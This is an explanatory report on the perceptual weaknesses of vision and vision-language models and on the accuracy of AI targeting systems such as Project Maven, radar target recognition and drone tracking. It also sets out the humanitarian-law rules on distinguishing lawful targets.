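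Two viewers can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, so the researchers also measured whether models and people failed on the same pictures. Let o be the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and let e be the share expected by chance, given how accurate each one is. Then

error consistency = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose a person and a model each classify 90 of 100 pictures correctly. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance. If they share five of their ten mistakes, they agree on 90%, and the error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. It would be 1 if they shared all ten mistakes and 0 if they shared only one.

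By this measure, models still differed substantially from people. The more accurate models' mistakes were more human-like on only five of the 17 sets, including sketches, silhouettes and the pictures with conflicting shape and texture. CLIP came closest to people overall. Its training on text does not fully explain this, because a ResNet-50 trained by the same method did very poorly on the altered pictures.

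Most models made similar mistakes, even when their designs were very different. Two models of the same design agreed much less if they were trained on very different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same data find the same shortcuts, which would also explain why switching to a more flexible design is not enough.

Shape bias continued to rise as models grew. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for a model more than five times as large as any earlier vision transformer, compared with 96% for humans and 22% for ResNet-50.

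Larger language models do not seem to have the same effect. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found no clear relationship between a vision-language model's shape bias and the size of the language model inside it. OpenAI's GPT-4V, one of the most capable models of its time, had one of the lowest shape biases in the study.

A high shape bias also does not guarantee human-like vision. In the 2021 comparison, models trained to resist adversarial examples had a stronger shape bias than nearly all the others. Yet they were less robust to random changes to the image, and rotating an image by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

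### Categories named in words

An older classifier has a fixed list of labels. CLIP and its successors avoid some of the problems this causes because they can compare a picture with any phrase, so a user can at least ask for burnt-out tanks separately from working ones. A vision-language model's description can include both the barbershop and the television in it, and the model can answer questions about the picture that nobody anticipated when the training data were collected.

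But a user who describes a category in words will sometimes need negation. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can distinguish, for instance, a street with cars from one without, and the models often did no better than chance. Further training on captions that contained negations helped, so a shortage of such captions was probably part of the cause. Many of the models tested were similar in type to CLIP, so the result may not apply to the chat models of late 2026.

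Developers can also train a model directly on human judgements of similarity. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) trained one model to imitate people who saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. They then used this model to adjust the representations of other models. The adjusted models matched human judgements better, both for fine distinctions, such as between two breeds of dog, and for broad ones, such as between animals and vehicles. They also generalised better to some unfamiliar images.

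This is good evidence that training can make a representation more human-like. But the representation captures how people group things in general, and the semantic gap also depends on what someone needs to know in a particular situation. For example, two identical trucks remain equally similar after one of them changes owners, even if someone needs to know who owns each truck.

### Circles and crossing lines

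Early vision-language models could describe a complicated photograph but sometimes couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested four leading models on seven very simple tasks, such as counting how often two lines cross or naming the circled letter in a word. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 58.07% accuracy.

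This failure has largely disappeared. The model card in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B* reports that this 2026 model, which anyone can download, scored 97.0% on the same test, and that a similar-sized model from Google scored 87.2%. The test has been public since 2024, so its questions or close copies of them may have been in the training data. A small check with new pictures suggests that this doesn't fully explain the improvement. Batra (2025), in *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, wrote code to draw nine simple images, including crossing lines, nested squares and a cat with six legs, and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly on all of them.

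Models still did poorly on harder versions in mid-2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 85 puzzles that mostly require scanning a whole picture or following something through it, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. GPT-5.5 solved nine of them (10.6%) and Claude Fable 5 solved three (3.5%), while three people averaged 96.1%. There were only five puzzles of each type, so the scores for individual types mean little, but the overall difference is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

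Progress also varies between skills. *VRIQ* (2026) tested models on visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests. On puzzles about rotated figures, 17 older or smaller models averaged 25.8%, about the same as guessing, while three leading models of 2026 scored between 55.1% and 84.8%. On puzzles that involve imagining an object in three dimensions, those three models averaged only 34.6%.

### Counting the legs that should be there

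A picture of a five-legged dog tests whether a model uses the picture or its knowledge of dogs. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators to add one leg to each of 91 animals, then asked five models how many legs the animals had. The models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, were right 2.12% of the time, although they had counted correctly on every unaltered picture in a preliminary test.

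The study also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns. The models averaged 17.05% accuracy across all seven kinds of picture, and about three quarters of their answers would have been correct for the familiar version. Telling the models to rely only on the image made little difference. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the background had helped trigger the familiar answer.

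A newer study shows a smaller but still serious problem. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and one in which the number of some part had changed, such as a rabbit with four ears. They gave 16 models four possible answers to each question. These are the average scores, with two of the models shown separately:

| | Normal picture | Altered picture |
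|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Best model on altered pictures named in the main results (Gemma 4 31B) | not stated separately | 64.6% |

When a model got an altered picture wrong, it gave the usual number 77% of the time. Models made this mistake more often when a part had been removed (64% to 67% of pictures) than when one had been added (22% to 36%). This matters in practice because damage often means a missing part, such as the turret of a tank.

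The scores are not directly comparable with those of Vo and colleagues, because the pictures and the form of the questions differ. They probably understate what the best current systems can do, because Alzahrani and colleagues did not test the most capable models and switched off step-by-step reasoning in most experiments. But switching it on for four models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points, and warning all 16 models that pictures might be altered raised it by 4.3 points.

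Models can also report an object because it would normally be there. Vo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ye-Bin and colleagues (2024) removed common objects from photographs and found that models often said the objects were still present. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found the same tendency in later models, using several kinds of altered images. When asked whether something was present, GPT-5 answered correctly 57.7% of the time and gave the answer suggested by prior knowledge 36.5% of the time. It gave that kind of answer 84.5% of the time on counting questions. On industrial images it was correct 85.1% of the time, so the tendency is weaker in some settings. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and has since replaced it several times.

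### Information that the answer leaves out

Some of these errors occur even though the model's representation contains the information it needs. Researchers can check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers. Vo and colleagues' probes of the image-processing parts of the models were right 95.26% of the time on leg counting. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also found enough information there to answer their questions about circles and lines. In both cases the models evidently had the visual information in usable form, but the part that produces the words did not use it properly.

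As a further sign of this, Alzahrani and colleagues found that when models gave the usual number, they had placed less weight on the part of the picture containing the ears or legs. Artificially increasing that weight reduced the errors. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted also helped, though only by 4.3 points.

Researchers train a probe to answer one question using the correct answers, an advantage the model lacks. The probe's success shows that the information is in the model and relatively easy to extract, not that the model has learned what the information is for. In a related explanation, *BabyVision* (2026) argues that models make mistakes on tasks that need no language because they lose visual details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact course of a tangled line.

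If these explanations are right, developers would have to change how the model uses its representation when it answers, because a better camera or a larger image processor would not remove the errors. This change may be easier than getting the information into the representation.

### Late 2026

The most recent tests include models close to the current best. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 2,876 questions that people can answer just by looking, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Three people independently answered each question correctly before it was included. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models tested, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly at least once in three attempts. It scored 83.4% on telling similar things apart but 27.5% on counting.

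Allowing three attempts raises the score on this test. A model with an even chance of success on each independent attempt would score 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. The researchers also discarded questions that current models already answered reliably, which lowers the score. Suppose a model can answer 9,500 of 10,000 easy questions. If the researchers discard 8,500 that it gets right, it scores 67% on the remaining 1,500, although it fails on only 5% of the original questions. The score of 65.6% therefore shows that the best models cannot answer some easy questions, but not how common those questions are.

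The 522 questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) come closer to testing high-level meaning, because they concern what a picture or video implies rather than what it shows, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why a person stops running after a bus. Reviewers rejected questions that could be answered by zooming in on the right spot, and questions on which people disagreed. Twenty people answered 93.1% correctly. GPT-6 Astra was again the best model, with 53.6%. It scored 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures, so it was not just guessing from the wording.

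Newer models do much better than their recent predecessors from the same company:

| Company | Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0% | GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32.6% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 24.5% | Muse Spark 1.3 | 37.4% |

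At this pace, the gap of about 40 points between people and the best model could shrink quickly. On the earlier geometry test, models went from just over half right to nearly perfect in about two years. But that test covered a narrow set of tasks that developers could prepare models for, and everyday scenes are not limited in this way.

The researchers also sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, such as size or the direction someone faces. Another 41% involved failing to infer something not visible, such as an earlier event or a motive, and only 5% were errors of logic. Questions about social situations were the hardest for most models. GPT-6 Astra answered 46.1% of them correctly, compared with 89.1% for people. A model that correctly labels everyone in a scene can therefore still misjudge what they are doing and why.

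### Pictures from above

Most of these tests use drawings or photographs taken from the ground. In satellite and drone images, objects are smaller and appear from an unfamiliar angle, and the internet has fewer captioned examples for models to learn from. A good score on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on overhead ones.

*SenseBench* (2026) tests vision-language models on the basic visual properties of satellite and aerial images rather than the objects in them. People correctly answered 89.8% of its questions about single images, compared with 75.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 62.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Gemini was almost as good as people on "whether" questions (87.2% against 90.6%) but far behind on "how" questions (59.9% against 90.3%). These models date from early 2026, and later ones have probably improved.

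An analyst who wants to find vehicles needs a model that can do more than judge image quality. A model could correctly judge that an image is blurred and still miss the truck in it, or find the truck in a sharp image despite answering questions about image quality poorly. Counting is also a basic task in overhead imagery. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.5% on the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*, which is a reason for caution even though those questions were selected to be hard for models.

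Specialised models trained on satellite images have an advantage in familiar tasks, but they can still learn shortcuts. Guo, Wan and colleagues tested nine recent building-damage models in 2026 and found that they judged buildings largely by their neighbours. A larger model also does not increase the resolution of the image, so it can only make better guesses about details the camera did not record.

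## What do AI targeting systems classify, and how accurately?

Most AI targeting systems classify objects by type, such as "tank", "pickup" or "person". Some also rank possible targets or estimate whether someone belongs to an armed group. In published tests their accuracy ranges from above 99% to below 25%, and it depends largely on how closely the test conditions resemble the training data. There are four main kinds:

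| Kind of system | Input | Output | Who or what acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and infrared target recognition | Radar or heat images | Vehicle type, such as "T-72" | An analyst, a vehicle's crew or the weapon itself |
| Object detection in drone video | Video frames | Marks on people, vehicles and other objects | Analysts who watch the video |
| Decision support | Many sources, including other classifiers' outputs | Ranked lists of possible targets and suggested weapons | Commanders and their staff |
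| Tracking in the last stretch of flight | The drone's own camera | Position of the chosen object in each frame | The drone's steering, usually after an operator orders the attack |

### Radar and infrared images

In synthetic aperture radar, a moving aircraft or satellite sends out radio pulses and a computer combines the echoes into an image. This works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have mostly tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Neural networks now correctly identify the vehicle in about 99% of the images.

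*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested how much of this score depends on the vehicle by blanking out the middle of every training and test image. Only a 16-pixel frame of ground remained, yet the network classified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. Researchers had warned since 2004 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same backgrounds.

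A newer collection has the same problem. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes radar images of 40 vehicle types in five scenes, which its developers collected partly because MSTAR's conditions were idealised. These are Shaya's results for both collections:

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
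| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

For the last row, Shaya trained the network on two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones. The network scored 96.8% on held-back images from the simple scenes. Removing the background improved accuracy in the cluttered scenes, so the background was misleading the network. But accuracy without the background was still only 30.8%, so the background explains just part of the drop. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more in familiar scenes and did no better in the cluttered ones, scoring 16.8%.

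Accuracy also falls as the radar's downward viewing angle gets further from the angles used in training. With the same amount of training data, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

Military systems compare images with a reference library, which may cover some vehicles from more angles than others. Shaya imitated this by training a network on 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and on another ten types at 15 degrees only. The network could not answer "unknown", so it had to give every image the name of a vehicle type it had been trained on. At 60 degrees, it recognised the ten types 9.0% of the time and mislabelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30. When the training data contained no images from 60 degrees, accuracy was higher, at 22.4%. The network had apparently learned to treat a steep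 viewing angle as evidence for the vehicles it had seen from that angle.

In *YOLOatr* (2025), Safdar, Akram and colleagues trained a detector on US Army infrared (heat) videos of four vehicles in a desert, including a T-72 tank, an SUV and a pickup, at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres. They measured its mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, labels them correctly and gives its correct detections the highest confidence scores. The detector scored 99.6% at the distances in its training data and 37.7% at 3 kilometres. At 3 kilometres, it scored highest on the tank (62.2%) and lowest on the pickup (16.3%), and only 28% of the objects it labelled "pickup" were pickups.

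Distant vehicles cover fewer pixels and lose their visible structure. Heat images also change with the weather, the time of day and the camera's calibration. The 99.6% is probably too high even for short distances, because the images were frames from one-minute videos with 30 frames a second, so many test frames must have looked almost identical to training frames.

The labels in these collections are unlikely to be wrong, because the people who recorded the images knew which vehicle was in front of the sensor. During a war, annotators may have to work out the vehicle type from the image. Even a correct label can lead to a wrong conclusion. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so recognising one does not show which side it belongs to.

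### Project Maven's drone video

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming more than analysts could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. An early demonstration model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. By the end of 2017 the team had sent its algorithms to special operations troops in Somalia, who found them useless and disconnected them.

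The troops later found that the models could sometimes help. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

At this stage, the models only flagged things in the video. *Raven Sentry*, an article on a later US intelligence tool, describes early Maven as a narrow object-recognition aid in which people remained central. A false detection therefore mainly wasted an analyst's time, as long as the analyst checked it properly.

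The models adapted poorly to new places. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the US Army used Maven to help Ukraine after the Russian invasion of 2022. At first the algorithms were not suited to snow or tanks. The Army gathered more satellite images and asked technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv.

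The best-known accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times's 2026 account of those figures, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

These numbers give only a rough idea of the system. A single accuracy figure does not separate missed objects from false alarms, which have very different consequences in targeting. The figure also can't be compared directly with the earlier report that most detections were wrong, because that report covered only what the models had flagged. Human analysts see less in bad weather too, so a fair comparison would need their score in the same conditions.

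Newer accuracy figures for Maven are hard to find. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) report that the Pentagon often keeps even basic information about how well its AI systems work from Congress and the public. Vision models have improved a great deal since 2024, so Maven may now be much more accurate, but outsiders can't check this.

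It is also unclear from the published results which failures caused the errors. Snow may have hidden the vehicles, or the models may have relied on a cue such as a dark shape against pale sand. Labels are another likely source of error, because annotators have to name small, blurred figures seen from above. Even a correct "person" label does not distinguish a fighter hiding in the bushes from a villager hiding from the fighting.

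### Maven Smart System

Project Maven grew into the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the US military used it in the air campaign that began in February 2026. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested weapons and a route of attack. Manson reports about 179 data feeds, and Toh and Ayoub list phone locations and social media among the sources.

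In late 2024 the Pentagon added Anthropic's language model Claude, which let commanders request lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. According to Manson, the language models sped up the steps leading to a decision but did not find the targets in images. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited other companies, including OpenAI.

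Human officers supposedly review every target before anyone orders a strike. They have many targets to review, since US forces hit about 1,000 in Iran in the first 24 hours.

Accuracy is harder to define for a system that ranks targets than for an object detector, because people can check whether an object was a tank but may not agree on whether it was the fourth most important target that day. The 60% figure covers only object recognition. Even if every object on the list were correctly identified, the ranking could still be poor.

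Accuracy also depends on the number of steps. If a recommendation depends on five steps that are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will be right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. Combining sources can correct errors, for instance when a second image shows that a supposed launcher is a crane, but only if the sources do not repeat the same mistake.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* uses a fictional strike to show how errors can pass from one component to the next. Software intercepts a text message and translates part of it as "launching soon". It traces the phone to a man called Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, based on his social media posts, contacts and movements. The system classifies anyone who scores seven or more as a member of the enemy army. An analyst has three minutes to check the evidence. A drone then films people loading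 trucks, and its software labels them "military-aged males" carrying large boxes.

All three failures could occur here. Christo's phone calls to soldiers are a wrong cue if he is a soldier's brother or sells soldiers food. If a translation program turns an innocent post into praise for the army, and the next model relies on the translation, the result is a wrong label. The label "boxes" may be correct, but the analyst infers from their size and the circumstances that they hold weapons. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, invented the story but states that advanced militaries already use the technologies in it.

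Databases can also supply outdated labels, such as listing a site as "military" years after its use has changed. Preliminary findings suggest this happened before the 2026 US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

### The last stretch of flight

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by a video link, which jamming can cut shortly before the drone reaches its target. Tracking software lets the drone continue without the link. Typically, the pilot marks an object on the screen, and the software searches each new frame for the patch that best matches the object and steers towards that patch.

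In effect, the tracker's only label is "the same object as before". It may switch to the wrong object if smoke covers the target or a similar vehicle drives past, especially if it relies on a cue that both vehicles share, such as a dark outline. If the operator marked a decoy, the tracker will follow it. The tracker may also keep following the right vehicle after the reason for attacking it has gone, for example if the crew has surrendered.

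Other drones can search for targets themselves. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Lancet among the AI-enabled drones already in use. The Lancet reportedly has autonomous targeting.

In the Air Force Times article, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open. This is a manufacturer's rough estimate rather than a test result, but Matviyuk has little obvious reason to understate what his industry's products can do. His company and the other Ukrainian makers interviewed leave the final decision to strike to an operator.

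American efforts have also run into difficulties. Manson reports that developers adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and trained them on images of Chinese ships. The algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but they were difficult to put on many different drones, and she concludes that target recognition on these drones has not yet succeeded. Toh and Ayoub add that autonomous drones sent to Ukraine by US start-ups were error-prone and easy to jam. Hit rates measured under stated conditions are hard to find for these drones, as are recent accuracy figures for Maven.

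### Target profiles

Some weapons strike without anyone checking what their sensors have detected. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, analysed them in the discussion paper *Target Profiles* (2019). With a gun or an ordinary bomb, a person decides where and when to apply force. These weapons instead apply force to a type of thing whenever their sensor data meet a set of conditions, called a target profile.

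A landmine has a very simple condition for detonating. An anti-personnel mine might explode under any weight above 10 kilograms. A soldier meets this condition, but so does a child or a cow. An anti-vehicle mine might require 150 kilograms, which excludes most people on foot but not a bus. Other weapons respond to the sound of a ship or the shape of a heat source.

A target profile is always an approximation of what its designers intended, because it can only use properties that the sensor measures. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines. A commander may want to destroy armoured vehicles, but civilian cars also have hot engines. The sensor would correctly detect a hot engine, and the weapon would then treat the car as an enemy vehicle. The designers have built this wrong inference into the weapon, so no analyst has a chance to question it.

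Making the profile narrower reduces this risk but creates a risk of missing real targets. A weapon that responds only to the exact heat pattern of one tank may miss that tank when its engine is cold or a net covers it.

Moyes therefore argues that a commander has to know everything likely to meet the conditions, including things nobody wants to hit. It would not be enough to test the engine-heat weapon on armoured vehicles and then tell the commander that it targets armoured vehicles. Machine learning makes this harder, because the developers themselves may be unable to list the conditions. Objects that trigger such a weapon by mistake may look nothing like the intended target to a person.

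The concept of a target profile applies less neatly when a person must act on a system's output before an attack. The Maven Smart System has no target profile in this sense, because a person must order the strike. A drone that only follows a marked vehicle is an intermediate case, because a person chose the vehicle but not the exact place and time of impact. A drone that searches for any T-72 and attacks it clearly has a target profile.

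### Why battlefield data differ from training data

In 2021, a US Air Force general described an experimental target-recognition program that failed when the viewpoint changed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

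The general, Daniel Simpson, was more worried by the program's confidence, which remained at 90%. If that figure were accurate, one output in ten would be wrong, but about three in four were. Simpson blamed the training data, on which any confidence score depends. This evidence comes from one official's spoken summary, which omitted the number of images and the details of the test, but Shaya's experiments with radar angles show a similar loss of accuracy under controlled conditions.

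Developers of driverless cars can respond to such failures by filming more streets. Photographing another country's missiles from every angle is much harder, and armies keep many of their images secret. Some developers therefore add artificial images, which help only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

More images would not remove the whole difference. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) argues that a system will not perform in conflict exactly as it did in testing, because the environment is too harsh, changeable and hostile. Dust, smoke and damaged sensors make the data less complete, and the enemy has a reason to make the data misleading, for example by hiding tanks under nets and putting out decoys.

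Holland Michel calls the resulting failures "known unknowns", because people know that some will occur but not which ones. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* (2021) gives examples. In a 2020 sales demonstration, an executive said that a targeting algorithm could tell military from civilian vehicles, while the video showed a walking person and a tree marked as identical targets. Users who have seen that mistake can watch for it, but they would have no warning if an infrared system mistook a cluster of radiators for a group of people and no test had included radiators.

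### What an alarm is worth

Even when a detector performs exactly as it did in testing, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through an area and 20 of them are military. A detector finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Military | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as military | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
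| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) are correct, but the detector classifies 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of 94.9%. A detector that never raised an alarm would be useless, yet its accuracy would be 98%.

The cause is the low base rate, meaning the small share of vehicles that are military. If half of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the same detector would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag 25, so about 95% of its alarms would be right. Test collections often contain similar numbers of each category, as Safdar and colleagues' did, so they can make alarms look far more reliable than they would be on an ordinary road.

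For 90% of the alarms to be right when only 20 vehicles are military, the detector could wrongly flag at most 2 of the 980 civilian ones, or 0.2%. A second sensor could also help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first sensor's, it would confirm about 16 of the 18 correct alarms and only two or three of the 49 false ones, so 87% of the confirmed alarms would be right. But if both sensors relied on the same wrong cue, such as a position near a military base, the second might confirm all 67 alarms, including the false ones.

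Now suppose that a detector finds every vehicle and nothing else. Its label, "vehicle", is correct all 1,000 times, but someone who treated each vehicle as military would be right only 20 times, or 2% of the time. Raising that figure would require a label that separates military from civilian vehicles and sensor data that shows the difference, because vehicle detection is already perfect.

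## Can a lawful target be recognised from sensor data?

Whether a label can separate military vehicles from civilian ones depends on what makes a vehicle military under the law. Some legal tests concern things a camera can record, such as a uniform or a white flag. Others concern how people are using an object or plan to use it, which an image may not show.

### Combatants and civilians

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as binding on every country. Article 48 requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, at all times.

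Combatants are, roughly, the members of a country's armed forces, apart from medical and religious staff. Everyone else is a civilian. No sensor can detect membership directly, but in wars between countries soldiers normally wear uniforms that show it. Wood (2025) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that a weapon then only has to match clothing to an enemy uniform about as well as a human soldier would, and that machines can already do this. But a uniform does not prove its wearer is a lawful target. An army medic may wear the same camouflage and carry a light weapon for self-defence, and the main visible difference may be a red cross on an armband.

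In many wars, some fighters wear no uniform. Civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance on what counts as taking a direct part. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or to hurt protected people or objects, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one party to the conflict against another.

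Someone who fires at soldiers clearly meets these conditions, and a camera can record it. But Wood acknowledges that keeping lookout, directing mortar fire by phone, carrying supplies to fighting units and planting bombs can also count. A man on a roof with a phone might be reporting troop positions or calling his family. Under the guidance, the answer depends on the purpose of the act itself, not on his private thoughts. A soldier or a machine therefore has to know what the call is for, which the video doesn't show.

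Lawyers also disagree about whether members of armed groups can be targeted when they are not fighting. Under the ICRC's guidance, they are lawful targets at any time only if their continuing role is to fight. The US military takes the broader view that belonging to the group can be enough. An insurgent group's cook could therefore be a civilian under the first view and a lawful target under the second. Annotators labelling training data for "enemy fighter" have to choose between these views, and better sensors would not resolve the disagreement.

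### Surrender and incapacity

Soldiers stop being lawful targets when they surrender, when the enemy captures them, or when wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend themselves. The legal term for all three is *hors de combat*, "out of the fight". Soldiers must clearly express their intention to surrender. Wood stresses this condition because many critics assume a weapon would have to work out what a soldier intends. Soldiers lay down their weapons and raise their hands, ships lower their flags, and aircraft waggle their wings. Wood reports that some autonomous platforms can already recognise such signals.

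This is a good answer for a person in plain view of a nearby camera, but it does not help someone who shouts "I surrender" at a weapon without a microphone, or a tank crew that waves a white flag at a missile guided by engine heat.

Incapacity is harder to recognise because a severe wound does not prove it, and a wounded soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target. An attacker who sees a motionless soldier has to judge whether he is unconscious, hiding or taking aim. Article 41 protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so an attacker's sincere belief that the soldier could still fight is not enough to make the attack lawful.

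What an attacker should recognise depends on the information available. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and see the people in it directly, whereas the pilot of a fast aircraft has almost no chance of noticing that the first pass left someone helpless. The law judges each by what they could reasonably have known at the time, a principle called the Rendulic rule after a German general tried by an American court at Nuremberg. Wood applies it to autonomous weapons too, so what a commander can be expected to know depends partly on the weapon's sensors and distance from the fighting.

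An army might then seem to benefit from using weapons whose sensors detect very little. Another rule partly prevents this by requiring attackers to choose weapons that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible. But that rule mentions only civilians and civilian objects, so it gives less reason to choose a weapon that can recognise wounded soldiers.

### Military objectives

An object is a military objective under Article 52 of the protocol if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

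Nature is the easiest of the four grounds to recognise. A tank or an artillery piece is military because of what it is, and its shape usually shows this. Location covers places such as a mountain pass or a bridge that one side needs to hold. A satellite image can show the bridge, but its importance depends on where both armies intend to go.

An object's use is what people are doing with it now, such as using a hotel as a barracks. Cameras may record soldiers entering and leaving, so an observer can sometimes infer use from behaviour. An object's purpose is its intended future use. If an army plans to turn a hotel into a headquarters next week, the building may not have changed yet, and the evidence is more likely to come from an intercepted order than from an image.

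The second condition depends on the moment of attack. A broken-down tank abandoned far behind the front still looks like a tank, but destroying it may bring no advantage. A classifier that labels it "tank" is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from the label alone that an attack would be lawful.

### Doubt and the duty to check

If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one. A similar presumption covers objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses, schools and places of worship. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt. When Britain joined, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an attacker has assessed the available information.

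Even an accurate confidence score for the label "armed" measures only how likely a person is to be armed, not how likely they are to be a lawful target. If 90% of the people whom a system labels "armed" really are armed, and half of the armed people in the district are fighters, then only about 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the people with the label are armed fighters.

Those who plan or decide on an attack must also "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. When a weapon searches for targets without a communications link, its sensors are the only source of new information after launch. Its users therefore have to establish before launch whatever those sensors can't show, and it has to remain true until impact. Expecting this may be reasonable for a missile that flies for two minutes towards a known column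 of tanks, but it is much less reasonable for a drone that circles a town for an hour.

### A warship, a truck, a school and a rifle

The same sensor can be nearly sufficient for one kind of target and almost useless for another:

| Target | What sensors may show | What decides whether it is a lawful target | What could differ without being visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | Outline, radar signals, flag | Membership of an enemy navy | Nationality, if two navies use the same class of ship |
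| Truck | Size, paint, sometimes the cargo | Army ownership or military use | What is under the cover, and for whom |
| School building | Walls, playground, people and vehicles nearby | Present or planned military use | Who sleeps there, and what an army intends |
| Person with a rifle | Weapon, clothing, posture, direction of aim | Membership of armed forces, or direct participation in hostilities | Why the person is armed |

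Identifying warships comes closest to a pure recognition task. Wood points out that nobody could reasonably confuse them with civilian ships. Hospital ships, which attackers must spare, are painted white with large red crosses. The remaining difficulty is identifying a warship's owner. For example, China and Russia have both operated Sovremenny-class destroyers, so a weapon that recognised the class would need other information, such as the ship's position or radio signals, to identify which country it belonged to.

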